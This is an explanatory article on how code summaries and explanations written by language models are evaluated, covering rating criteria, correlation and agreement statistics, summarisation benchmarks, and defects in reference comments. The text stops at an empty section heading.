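# Evaluating code summaries and explanations written by language models

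## What a code summary is and how its quality is scored

A code summary is a short description, in ordinary language, of what a piece of code does. It is usually one or a few sentences long and covers a single function, though people also summarise classes, files and whole projects. Researchers have tried to automate the writing of summaries for about two decades. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) describes how researchers began with templates and keyword extraction, then trained neural networks on pairs of code and comments, and since 2022 have mostly prompted large language models.

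A code explanation is longer than a summary and also tells the reader how the code works, or why it works that way. By the criteria in *DocAgent* (2025), which presents a system of cooperating models that write documentation, a helpful description should cover the code's purpose, when someone would use it, the reasoning behind its design and its limits. The boundary between summary and explanation is loose, and the same text often contains both.

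That block of text is often a docstring, the documentation a programmer attaches to a function. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), Python's style document for docstrings, defines one as a string that is the first statement of a module, class, function or method. For obvious cases, it recommends a single line phrased as a command ("Return that"). Longer docstrings add the arguments, return values, side effects and exceptions. Because docstrings sit next to the code they describe, researchers can gather them in bulk from public repositories and use them as references, meaning human-written descriptions against which they compare a model's. A benchmark is a fixed collection of code with a fixed task, usually with references, that lets researchers compare models on equal terms.

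### Who reads these descriptions

The traditional readers of code summaries are maintainers, who read the description of an unfamiliar function before changing it. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) lists delayed debugging and higher maintenance costs among the results of a misleading description. Reviewers read descriptions to judge whether a change does what it should, and newcomers to a project read them to find their way around the code.

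Learners are another group. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), based on 621 diaries by 207 students, describes some who added model-written code to a team project without knowing why it worked and got stuck later when they had to modify it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), discussing the same study, notes that some students instead used the model as an aid to understanding.

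The newest readers are people who supervise code that a model wrote. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how well people understand such code. Each of their 35 participants wrote one short Java method alone and produced another with the help of a chat model. The experimenter then planted mutations (small edits that change what a program does) in both methods and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants worked 20% faster on the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the mutations. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. These differences appeared even though single methods are about the easiest code to keep in mind.

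Professional developers report the same problem at a larger scale. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), they described coding agents that produced code faster than anyone could understand it, and some asked for review tools that summarise what a generated change does. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) already use models to rebuild their understanding of AI-written code, though one warned that generated explanations are only a starting point. A supervisor who didn't write the code can't check a description of it against memory, and so is more likely to miss an error.

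### Why text is harder to score than code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its code-writing model Codex, scored generated programs with unit tests, which run a function on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. A function that passes counts as correct, however it is written. The researchers also trained a related model to write docstrings, partly for safety reasons, since such a model could describe what generated code was for. They had no automatic way to check the docstrings, so they graded 1,640 of them by hand, ten for each of 164 problems, and accepted a docstring only if it described the code accurately and specified it uniquely.

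By that standard, 20.3% of the docstrings were correct, compared with 32.2% of the programs from a similar code-writing model. The most common faults were leaving out an important detail, such as a requirement to round to two decimal places, and making up a task from the function's name while ignoring its body. Hand grading caught both, but it takes so much work that few teams would want to repeat it for every new model.

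Tests have faults too. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, examined a benchmark of 230 Java problems and found that an empty function passed the tests for nine of them. But a researcher can repair a weak test suite by adding tests, whereas no list of acceptable descriptions is ever complete.

Take a small Python function:

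```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]
```

A heap is a list that a program keeps partly ordered, here so that the smallest element always sits in the first position, `self.heap[0]`. If the heap is empty, the function returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". Now consider three descriptions of it, all of them made up for illustration:

- The reference: "Return the smallest element, or None if the heap is empty."
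- A correct paraphrase: "Gives back the minimum item and yields nothing when no items are stored."
- A wrong summary: "Return the largest element, or None if the heap is empty."

The paraphrase shares only one word with the reference, "the". The wrong summary matches the reference in ten of eleven words, but a programmer who trusted it would use the wrong end of the data. Any method that scores descriptions by their wording has to handle both cases.

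The example is also difficult because the function's own code doesn't show that position 0 holds the smallest element. That depends on how the other methods of the class add and remove items. If they kept the largest element in front, the "wrong" summary would be true and the reference false. The function's name is a strong hint, but names can mislead. Functions in real projects normally depend on code defined elsewhere. In the benchmark that Bae and colleagues built, about 86% of them do.

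### What raters look for

When researchers ask people to rate a summary, they usually split quality into several questions. Crupi and colleagues used three, each on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is better. Content adequacy measures how fully the summary covers the information a reader could infer from the code. Conciseness measures how well it avoids unnecessary information. The third question covers fluency and understandability. A 5 means the summary is easy to read without special knowledge, a 3 means it is easy for developers who already know the system, and a 1 means it is both hard to read and ungrammatical. For the third question, earlier work had asked about fluency alone. Crupi and colleagues added understandability because modern models seldom write clumsy English but can easily write something only a specialist can follow.

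"Return the smallest element" would score well on conciseness and fluency as a summary of `get_min`, but lower on content adequacy, because it omits what happens when the heap is empty, which a caller needs to know.

These three questions are common, but many studies use others. *Automatic Code Summarization* (2019), a review of older research, lists studies that rated summaries on various combinations of accuracy, completeness, usefulness and closeness to the source code. In *CodeExp* (2022), raters scored longer docstrings from 0 to 4 on whether they give a reader a basic understanding of the code, how well they cover parameters, return values, exceptions and branches, whether they are correct and relevant, and whether they read well. A 4 for "adequacy" may therefore mean different things in different studies.

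Factual consistency deserves separate treatment. It asks whether every statement in a description is true of the code. The wrong summary of `get_min` is short and fluent, and it addresses both the normal case and the empty one, so a rater working through the three questions above has to decide how many points of content adequacy a single false word should cost. Reasonable people will decide differently. To find out what sort of false statements models make, Bae and colleagues had three annotators go through 300 summaries that three models had written of 100 real functions. Almost all the problems fell into four types, which are easy to transfer to `get_min`:

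| Type of error | Share of errors found | What it would look like for `get_min` |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 35% | "Returns the largest element" |
| Irrelevant context | 33% | "Used by the scheduler to pick the next job" |
| Type | 15% | "Returns a list" |
| Name | 14% | "Reads the first entry of `self.queue`" |

The shares come from Qwen-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4, and may well differ for current models. The irrelevant-context row is a difficult case because the sentence about the scheduler might be true, but nobody could confirm it from the code, and a reader can't tell it apart from the statements that the code supports.

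### How a score is itself tested

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers want automatic scores. They usually test an automatic score by checking whether it rises and falls with human ratings. Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025) do this in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*. They take summaries that several people have rated, average the ratings for each summary to reduce the effect of individual disagreements, compute the automatic score for the same summaries, and calculate the correlation between the automatic scores and the average ratings.

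Suppose five summaries came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Summary | Mean human rating | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 |
| D | 4 | 0.40 |
| E | 5 | 0.90 |

Three correlation coefficients are in common use. Each runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship of the kind it measures.

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points are to a straight line. Here it is 0.86. The swap of B and C lowers it, and so does the jump to 0.90 at the end, because a straight line fits that jump badly.

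Spearman's coefficient uses only the rank of each number, not the distances between numbers. With no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a summary's two ranks and n is the number of summaries. The two ranks differ by 1 for B and for C, so Σd² is 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If E had scored 0.50 instead of 0.90, Pearson's coefficient would rise to 0.90 and Spearman's would stay at 0.9. Robinson and Kummerfeld prefer Spearman's because it does not require normally distributed data.

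Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of summaries that people and the score put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five summaries make ten pairs, so if nine are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Kendall's coefficient is often lower than Pearson's or Spearman's on the same data. For one automatic method on Python summaries, Bae and colleagues found 0.42 (Pearson), 0.41 (Spearman) and 0.36 (Kendall). It would therefore be a mistake to compare one paper's Kendall value with another paper's Spearman value.

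A high correlation also doesn't rule out important errors. If B were a false summary of some function and C a true one, the automatic score in the table would rank B above C, and Spearman's coefficient would still be 0.9.

All of this takes the human ratings as the standard, so it matters whether the raters agree with one another. Correlation is the wrong tool for that question. Imagine that one person rates three summaries 1, 2 and 3 while another rates the same three 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings correlate perfectly, yet they never once give the same mark. Researchers mostly use Krippendorff's alpha instead, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

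alpha = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement actually observed and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance had handed out the same marks. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. For the two raters just described, treating the marks as evenly spaced numbers, alpha is exactly 0.

A small example from Krippendorff shows why raw percent agreement overstates reliability. Two observers sort ten items into 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Between them they use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times, so two marks drawn at random from those twenty would differ about 44% of the time. The observers differ on 40% of the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

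Agreement between people rating summaries varies a great deal. Crupi and colleagues calculated an alpha of about 0.2 for content adequacy in an older dataset by Roy and colleagues, in which 226 developers had rated summaries of Java methods. They then collected their own ratings of 1,163 summaries. Three people rated each summary, drawn from a pool of nine, and they had written guidelines for every mark. Alpha for content adequacy was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The guidelines probably helped, but the new raters were also a small group with a background in code summarisation, and they rated different summaries.

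Crupi and colleagues would call an agreement of 0.69 "substantial", the label they give to anything from 0.61 to 0.80. A common rule in the social sciences is stricter. It treats ratings as reliable at 0.8 or above, allows tentative conclusions down to 0.667, and discards the rest. By that rule, only the Java ratings for content adequacy are reliable enough to use. The ratings for conciseness (0.58 and 0.57) and for fluency and understandability (0.62 and 0.56) would be discarded. People agree more on whether a summary covers the code than on whether it is brief or readable, and noise in the less reliable ratings affects any test of an automatic score against them.

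Even reliable ratings are opinions about a text. Robinson and Kummerfeld acknowledge that the raters in these datasets judge the summary directly, and that nobody tests whether it helps a developer complete a task.

Automatic scores are either reference-based or reference-free. Reference-based scores compare a summary with a human-written one, either by shared words, as the widely used BLEU does, or by similarity of meaning. Reference-free scores use only the summary and the code. They include most LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate summaries, and methods that check individual statements against the program. In round-trip tests, a model rebuilds the program from its summary, and unit tests check whether the rebuilt program works.

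## Which benchmarks exist and why there are so few

Researchers have built many more benchmarks for writing code than for describing it. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 291 software-engineering benchmarks that had appeared by June 2025 and been used to test language models. It counts 102 for code generation and 11 for code summarisation.

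Four of the 11 benchmarks are older than today's large language models: PCSD (2017), JCSD and Deepcom (both 2018) and Funcom (2019). They are big collections of Python or Java functions, each paired with a programmer's comment. CodeXGLUE, released in 2021, combines summarisation with several other coding tasks. Funcom-java-long, CAPYBARA, BinSum and CroCoSum followed in 2023, and P-CodeSum and FILE-CS in 2024. All 11 score a summary by comparing it with a reference.

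CroCoSum is on the list by mistake. The "code" in its name refers to code-switching, the mixing of two human languages in one text, in this case English and Chinese. PoorCodeSumEval, a 2024 benchmark that tests summaries of hard-to-read code, belongs on the list, but Hu and colleagues put it under code generation. With both corrections, the total is still 11. Nine of these cover code as programmers normally see it. The other two, CAPYBARA and BinSum, test descriptions of compiled programs, which are useful to security analysts who have no source code.

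A larger survey, *Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar imbalance. It covers 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, of which 235 are for code generation. Code reasoning, which includes tasks such as predicting a program's output, came second with 85. Program repair and defect detection followed, and summarisation was fifth.

Code summarisation may have fewer benchmarks than it appears to, because the category is loose. For each of the five most common tasks, Cao and colleagues picked the five most cited benchmarks and the newest. The newest they list under summarisation, ContextCRBench, is really about code review. One of the most cited, a set of Java datasets in three sizes, tests whether a model can predict a method's name. Another, HumanEvalPack, does include a description task, a round-trip test called HumanEvalExplain.

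### Why the gap opened

The imbalance is fairly recent. For the years up to 2019, Hu and colleagues list seven benchmarks for generating or recommending code and four for summarising it. For 2022 alone, they list 17 for generating or recommending code and none for summarising it.

Between those dates OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 problems with unit tests that it used to measure Codex, and running tests became the normal way to score generated code. The most obvious explanation for the shortage is that no such test exists for text. The two most common methods Cao and colleagues found for checking outputs, passing tests (38% of benchmarks) and exactly matching a stored answer (29%), don't work for a summary.

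The recent growth in code reasoning benchmarks fits this explanation, since some of the interest in whether models understand code has evidently gone into tasks that are easier to mark. Researchers released 19 such benchmarks in 2024 and 61 in 2025, and many of them test for a single right answer, such as the value a function returns. RepoQA, one of the most cited, is close to summarisation in reverse, because the model is given a description and has to find the matching function in a long stretch of code.

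The ability to test a task's output is apparently not enough to make the task popular with benchmark developers. Tests work on a translated program just as they do on a new one, yet Hu and colleagues found only 13 benchmarks for code translation.

Human rating is the usual substitute for a test, and it is slow. The Python test set of CodeXGLUE has 14,918 functions. Having three people rate one model's summary of each function would take 44,754 ratings, or about 746 hours at one minute per rating. Researchers therefore rate small samples. In one study that Farjana and colleagues reviewed, two experts judged summaries of 25 C and C++ functions. In another, two of the study's authors judged 366 samples of commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a saved change.

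But people who build benchmarks don't avoid manual work in general. Cao and colleagues found that the number of new benchmarks whose makers checked the data by hand rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025. That checking is done once, whereas a benchmark that relies on ratings needs new ratings for every model. Most existing summarisation datasets never depended on ratings. Their makers took comments from public code and used word-overlap scores, which take almost no computation. So the expense of rating is a better explanation for how crudely these benchmarks score summaries than for how few of them there are.

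Researchers also keep reusing the same data. CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions and their comments in six programming languages, is the source of the summarisation data in CodeXGLUE. Of the 29 studies that Farjana and colleagues reviewed, 14 used one of these two collections or a sample from them. With this data, researchers can get BLEU scores for six languages without building a new dataset. Even P-CodeSum, a separate benchmark, consists of 1,500 pairs sampled from CodeXGLUE.

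Reuse is just as common in code generation, but there it produces new benchmarks. Cao and colleagues traced at least 15 later benchmarks back to HumanEval. Some add tests to its problems, and others translate the problems into more programming languages. Part of the gap in the number of benchmarks therefore comes from naming, since a harder version of HumanEval gets its own name and a new sample of CodeSearchNet usually doesn't.

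Developers have meanwhile turned to agents, in which a model edits files and runs commands until it has finished a whole task. Cao and colleagues counted 35 new project-level benchmarks in 2024 and more than 90 in 2025. Over a dozen of the 2025 benchmarks have names modelled on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can resolve real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. Interest in agents probably helps to sustain the gap, but it can't have caused it, because the count was already 17 to none in 2022, before coding agents were in common use.

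Model developers did sometimes report scores for descriptions in those years. The papers that introduced InCoder and ERNIE-Code, two models from the early 2020s, both include BLEU scores for describing code in text. The lack of a test for descriptions still seems the best explanation, because the two fields diverged just as tests became the standard for generated code. But the only evidence for this is the timing. Models also became much better at writing whole functions in the same period, which would have attracted benchmark builders anyway.

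### What researchers use in practice

Farjana and colleagues show how researchers use existing benchmarks. They searched six digital libraries for work on summarising code by prompting a language model and narrowed 5,739 results to 29 studies. They excluded less prominent venues and kept only three preprints, so the 29 studies represent established academic practice better than they represent the newest work.

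Of the 29 studies, 21 evaluated summaries of single functions or methods. Another four were about commit messages, which describe a change to code rather than the code itself. That leaves at most four on files, modules or whole repositories. Java and Python were the main programming languages regardless of prompting style.

About 55% of the studies used large shared collections such as CodeSearchNet and CodeXGLUE. Roughly 24% used more specialised datasets, and 14% built their own. A dataset built for one study suits its question, but other researchers seldom have results on the same data for comparison.

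The choice of score varies less. Twenty-two of the 29 studies reported at least one overlap score, which is based on the words a summary shares with a reference. This was usually BLEU, often with ROUGE-L and METEOR. Only three studies reported a score based on similarity of meaning, all alongside overlap scores. Two used SIDE, a newer score that measures how well a summary matches the code. People rated summaries in 12 studies and an LLM judge did so in eight. Some studies used both, and 15 used neither.

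Evaluation has changed only a little in more recent studies. Of the seven from 2025, four still relied mainly on overlap scores, two included a score for similarity of meaning, and one reported SIDE.

One result in the review shows why this habit matters. Khan and Uddin asked Codex to document functions, first with only an instruction and then with one worked example added, which raised the best overall BLEU score from 12.81 to 20.63. The example showed Codex what length and style of comment to write, and a summary in the right style shares more words with the reference. A single example is unlikely to have taught Codex much about programming, but someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the model had become much better at understanding code.

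According to Farjana and colleagues, only about 7% of studies test models under controlled or adversarial conditions. In one of them, Zhang and colleagues altered 1,000 Python programs without changing their behaviour, then measured how often the alterations misled a model. The model had to choose a single word as its "summary", which is easy to mark but very different from a sentence of documentation.

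### Files, modules and repositories

One weakness that Hu and colleagues find in existing summarisation benchmarks is that most present a small piece of code without the file or project around it. That context can determine whether a summary is true, as with `get_min`. A newcomer to a project may also need an explanation of a whole module more than one of any single function in it.

Sun and colleagues, whose work is covered in the review by Farjana and colleagues, built a dataset from ten hand-picked Java projects. They compared three ways of presenting a large piece of code to a model: giving it all the code, giving it a reduced version, or having it summarise the parts and then summarise those summaries. For a single file, the full code produced the most accurate results. For a module of several files, summarising the parts first did better, partly because the full code may not fit into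 the model's input. Five software engineers and GPT-4 rated the summaries, and the researchers used no overlap score.

RepoSummary, a system by Zhu and colleagues, describes a whole repository by its features, meaning what the software lets users do. It groups methods that contribute to the same feature, even across folders, and links each feature to its code. The researchers tested it on three Java projects and measured what share of the features in the human-written documentation the generated text covered. Coverage rose from about 61% to 71%. This measure still uses human writing as the reference, but it compares content rather than wording. False statements about a covered feature don't lower the score.

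Makharev and colleagues saved effort by modifying existing datasets, ClassEval for classes and CodeSearchNet for repositories. At the repository level, they gave models 12, 25 or 50 extra pieces of code retrieved from the same project. The extra code made no significant difference by itself but helped noticeably when the prompt also contained example summaries. Models may need to be shown how to use context, but the examples may also have affected only style. Most of the study's scores compare a summary with a reference, and examples can raise such scores just by bringing the summary's style closer to the reference's, as they probably did for Codex.

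The table below lists these datasets. In the last column, "overlap" stands for BLEU and similar scores, and "meaning" for scores based on similarity of meaning.

| Dataset | Year | Unit of code | Languages | Size | Source of references | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCSD | 2017 | Function | Python | 92,545 pairs | Developers' comments | Overlap |
| JCSD | 2018 | Method | Java | 87,136 pairs | Developers' comments | Overlap |
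| Deepcom | 2018 | Method | Java | 69,708 pairs | Developers' comments | Overlap |
| Funcom | 2019 | Method | Java | 2.1 million pairs | Developers' comments | Overlap |
| CodeXGLUE | 2021 | Function | Six | 14,918 functions in the Python test set | Developers' comments | Overlap, meaning |
| Funcom-java-long | 2023 | Method | Java | 8,192 methods | Developers' comments | Overlap |
| CAPYBARA | 2023 | Compiled function | C | 7,826 pairs | Developers' comments | Overlap |
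| BinSum | 2023 | Compiled function | C | 557,664 functions | Developers' comments | Overlap, meaning |
| P-CodeSum | 2024 | Function | Six | 1,500 pairs | CodeXGLUE | Overlap |
| FILE-CS | 2024 | File | Python | 98,236 pairs | Developers' comments | Overlap |
| PoorCodeSumEval | 2024 | Function | Java, Python, Go | 101,520 functions | Developers' comments | Overlap, meaning |
| HumanEvalExplain | 2024 | Function | Six | 984 problems | None needed | Tests on the rebuilt program |
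| Sun and colleagues' projects | 2025 | File, module | Java | 10 projects | Project documentation | Human ratings, LLM judge |
| RepoSummary's projects | 2025 | Repository | Java | 3 projects | Manual documentation | Feature coverage, human ratings, LLM judges |
| DocAgent's repositories | 2025 | Function, class | Python | 164 repositories | None needed | LLM judge, check against the code |

Benchmarks are much smaller when the code to be described is larger than a single file. A script can collect millions of commented functions from public code, but a good description of a module or a repository takes much longer to write and to judge. Ten projects are enough to compare three ways of prompting, but too few to show that a model would do equally well on other kinds of code, such as scientific software or code for embedded devices, which Hu and colleagues say existing benchmarks neglect.

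### Languages other than English

Nearly all of this work is designed for English readers. In the survey by Cao and colleagues, 577 of the 672 benchmarks use English, 16 use Chinese and 15 use Russian. An earlier multilingual dataset, MCoNaLa, has 341 description-code pairs in Spanish, 210 in Japanese and 345 in Russian. It was designed for generating code, and ERNIE-Code reversed the pairs to test descriptions.

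*CodeClarity* (Chakraborty, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeClarity-Bench, which covers six programming languages and six natural languages. Reference-based scores measure a summary's surface similarity to a reference, an LLM judge rates whether its meaning is adequate, and automatic checks cover its identifiers (the names in the code) and its script (the writing system). The automatic checks address problems that rarely arise in English. A model writing in another language may translate a function's name, so that readers can't search the code for it, or may use the wrong script.

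Overlap scores such as BLEU can penalise languages with rich morphology, where words change form according to their role in the sentence. In English, "reads the file" and "reads from the file" both contain the word "file". In Turkish, the corresponding words are "dosyayı" and "dosyadan", which a score that compares whole words treats as unrelated. A Turkish summary can therefore lose a match because of a small grammatical choice that would leave the English word unchanged, so a lower BLEU score in Turkish doesn't show that the model understood the code less well.

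Chakraborty and colleagues report that the LLM judge gave more consistent results across languages and tracked meaning better. A consistent judge could still be wrong, since it could overlook the same mistakes in every language. Ratings by developers who read those languages would help settle whether the judge is right, and the researchers have published the benchmark and their evaluation code partly so that others can collect such ratings.

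## Where human references come from and what is wrong with them

Most references began as comments that programmers wrote for one another. Researchers collect these comments by script because expert annotation is so expensive. Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, explain that they couldn't afford expert annotations for enough functions to train a large model, so they built "a proxy dataset of lower quality" from existing documentation. They wanted to improve code search and used the documentation in place of the queries that people might type. Other researchers later reused the documentation as correct answers for summarisation.

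### From public code to a dataset

CodeSearchNet is a good example of the usual steps:

1. Husain and colleagues chose public GitHub projects that at least one other project uses. They left out forks (copies of other projects) and anything without a licence that allows redistribution.
2. A parser split the code into functions, and a text-matching rule found the documentation attached to each one. Of about 6 million functions, about 2 million had some.
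3. The researchers cut the documentation down to its first paragraph, to bring it closer to the length of a search query.
4. They removed documentation of fewer than three tokens (roughly, words), functions of fewer than three lines, functions with "test" in their names, constructors, and standard methods such as Python's `__str__`.
5. They looked for identical and nearly identical functions and kept one copy of each.
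6. They put 80% of the data in a training set, 10% in a validation set for tuning and 10% in a test set, with all the functions of a project in the same set.

The `get_min` function from earlier would barely qualify for the dataset, because its body has the minimum three lines. The dataset excludes the two-thirds of functions that have no documentation, so it tests models only on functions that somebody thought worth documenting, although the others need a summary more.

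Lu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, found web links and image tags in some of this documentation and added four more rules. They dropped a pair if the code didn't parse, or if the documentation had fewer than 3 or more than 256 tokens, contained special strings such as "http://", or was empty or not in English. About 1.0 million pairs remained, including 52,561 for testing. The languages are unevenly represented, with 280,652 pairs for Python and 27,588 for Ruby.

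Funcom is larger but covers only Java. *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization* (LeClair and McMillan, 2019) describes how filtering reduced it from 51.8 million methods to 2.1 million method-comment pairs. Each reference is the first sentence of a method's comment, in English and between 3 and 13 words long. The filters also removed methods of more than 100 words and files containing the phrase "generated by", a common sign that a tool wrote the code.

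An older dataset uses question titles from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, instead of comments. Iyer, Konstas and colleagues built it to train a system called CODE-NN, described in *Summarizing Source Code using a Neural Attention Model* (2016). They paired each title with the code in the question's accepted answer, provided that the answer contained exactly one piece of code. Many titles, such as "How can I make this query easier to write?", don't describe the code, so the researchers trained a classifier to filter them out. It rejected 55% of the titles for C# and 22% of those for SQL, a language for querying databases, leaving 66,015 C# pairs and 32,337 SQL pairs. The classifier was right only a little over 73% of the time, so many unrelated titles must have stayed in.

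### Comments that are empty, automatic or garbled

Shi, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Building on the Rock?*, checked how much noise such scripts leave. Nine people sorted 1,600 pairs from four datasets by hand until they stopped finding new kinds of defect, ending with 12. The researchers then wrote rules to detect each kind and ran them over the full datasets. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each of ten defects. JCSD is the Java dataset that some papers call TL-CodeSum, and the CodeSearchNet column covers only Java.

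| Defect | Example of the resulting pair | Funcom | JCSD | CodeSearchNet | PCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence cut short | "returns the high value" | 17.1 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 15.9 |
| Text beyond the first sentence | A summary ending in "arguments course data" | 0.0 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Leftover tags or links | "p builds the jaspic application context p" | 9.7 | 3.2 | 24.4 | 0.5 |
| Names split into words | "j text field" for `jTextField` | 24.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
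| Remains of a comment in another language | "jsonarray bean list arraylist" | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Question | "do we need to show the upgrade wizard prompt" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Placeholder or note to self | "description of the method" | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Routine code | "test the constructor" for `testConstructor` | 29.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Empty function | A ten-word comment on a method with no body | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
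| Exact duplicate | The same code twice | 0.6 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Any of the 12 defects | | 65.8 | 41.9 | 37.2 | 31.2 |

Many of these faults come from the scripts rather than the programmers. The full version of the first example was "Returns the high-value for an item within a series", but the sentence ran over two lines and the script took only the first line.

The bottom row overstates how many references are wrong. For example, "j text field" is understandable, and "test the constructor" is true, though not very informative. The figure for routine code in Funcom is 29.8%, even though its makers had removed automatically generated code, because they searched for the phrase "generated by", whereas Shi, Mu and colleagues flagged routine methods such as getters, setters and tests, some of which people presumably typed themselves.

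To test how the noise affects models, Shi, Mu and colleagues trained three older summarisation systems on the original data and again on cleaned data, then tested both versions on the same cleaned test set. BLEU rose in all 12 combinations of system and dataset, by between 11% and 73%. (The paper's percentages are smaller because the researchers divided each gain by the score after cleaning, not the score before.) The biggest relative gain was on CodeSearchNet, where a system called Rencos went from 2.64 to 4.56 on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing the same number of pairs at random lowered the score in 11 of the 12 cases, so the smaller size of the cleaned training sets can't explain the gains.

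Systems trained on the original data learned to reproduce its faults. For one method, all three systems wrote "returns the value for the cell at code column index code and". Both instances of "code" are left over from formatting tags.

This experiment is about training data. Every system was tested on cleaned data, so the experiment can't show how much noisy references distort a score. That question is more pressing than the one about training data now that researchers mostly prompt models they didn't train. A prompted model wouldn't normally put a stray "p" at each end of a sentence, so against the reference in the table it would score lower than an older system that had learned to add them.

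### Comments that no longer match the code

Rules that look for tags and question marks can't detect whether a comment is true. Programmers often change a function without updating its comment. Shi, Mu and colleagues give the example of a JCSD method that returns nothing but has the comment "Read information object and return pointer". They don't count such cases. Husain and colleagues acknowledge that some comments in CodeSearchNet are outdated, but they couldn't determine how many describe their code accurately. Counting the inaccurate comments would require reading each function and checking every statement about it, which is the same work that makes grading summaries laborious.

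An outdated reference can cause a correct summary to score lower than a wrong one. If a programmer reversed the order of the heap behind `get_min` and forgot to update the docstring, the "wrong" summary from earlier would become correct but still lose points.

Recent work has tried to filter out such pairs automatically. *Not All Tokens Matter* (Afrin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Vitale and colleagues, who found that many pairs still didn't match after cleaning with the rules of Shi, Mu and colleagues. Vitale and colleagues ranked the training pairs by SIDE, which measures how well a summary fits its code, and discarded the worst half. A model trained on the remaining half scored about as well as one trained on all the pairs, and needed less training. The discarded pairs evidently taught the model little, but that doesn't mean half of all the pairs were mismatched, since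 the researchers chose the cut-off themselves.

### Test items that a model has already seen

If a test function was also in the training data, a model can repeat its comment without working anything out. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that 20% of the code in JCSD consisted of exact duplicates. Removing the duplicates from the test set reduced it from 8,714 methods to 6,449, and scores dropped sharply. Astattgru's BLEU score fell from 27.11 to 7.50, while CODE-NN's fell from 26.04 to 8.90. CODE-NN now scored higher than Astattgru, so the duplicates had affected the ranking too.

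Even when methods from the same project aren't identical, they share names and phrasing, so a system trained on some of them has an advantage on the rest. LeClair and McMillan split the Funcom data into training and test sets in two ways, with four random splits each. The average BLEU score was 17.41 when they kept each project in one set and 23.02 when they assigned methods individually. Shi, Wang and colleagues found a much larger difference on the Java part of CodeSearchNet, where a system called NCS scored 6.66 with a split by project, 17.96 by class and 25.17 by method.

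LeClair and McMillan consider the higher score false, because a system normally has to describe projects it has never seen. They make an exception for a tool inside a programmer's editor, which can reasonably learn from the project it is working on, as long as in testing it learns only from code older than the code it describes.

Even a careful split between training and test data can't ensure that a large language model wasn't trained on the test examples, because its training data comes from far outside the dataset. CodeSearchNet is drawn from well-used public projects and has itself been public since 2019, so current models have very probably trained on many of its functions with the comments included. Outsiders can't easily tell how many, since developers seldom publish their training data. Question-answering tests about popular libraries have a similar weakness, because models may have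 memorised the documentation.

One remedy is to use newer code. Afrin and colleagues built PyBench, a set of 500 Python functions and summaries they selected by hand from recent GitHub projects. This helps with models whose training data predates the code, but the set will become less useful as newer models are released.

### Purposes that the function doesn't show

The "empty function" in the noise table comes from Funcom. It is a method named `end()` with an empty body and the comment "Specifies the behaviour of the automaton in its end state". The comment may be good documentation, perhaps for programmers who are meant to fill in the body themselves, but it is an unfair reference because nobody could work it out from the code.

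Only 1.6% of Funcom's methods are empty, but a method with a body can also have a purpose that the body doesn't reveal. LeClair and McMillan found that 70% of the words in Funcom's comments don't occur in the methods they describe. Many of those words are general terms for something the code does in detail, so the figure doesn't measure missing information. It does mean a model can't write most references by copying words from the code.

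*Context Matters* (Petrachini, de França and Araújo, 2026) tested how much the surrounding code improves a model's summary of a function. Three models each summarised 6,932 methods from 12 established Python projects with different amounts of context. The average BLEU score, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.06 with only the function, 0.08 with the rest of the class stripped of all documentation, and 0.17 when the neighbouring code kept its documentation.

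So the surrounding comments helped far more than the surrounding code. Some of the benefit came from real information. The method `apparent_encoding`, for example, guesses which character encoding a web page uses. A summary written with access to the documentation correctly added that the program falls back on this guess when no encoding is set, which is evident only from another part of the file. But some of the benefit probably came from style. For Gemini 3 Flash, the summaries' similarity scores improved much more than an LLM judge's ratings of them. Petrachini and colleagues think the model had adopted the project's commenting style, which brought its summaries closer to the references without making them much more informative.

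### When the model writes better than the reference

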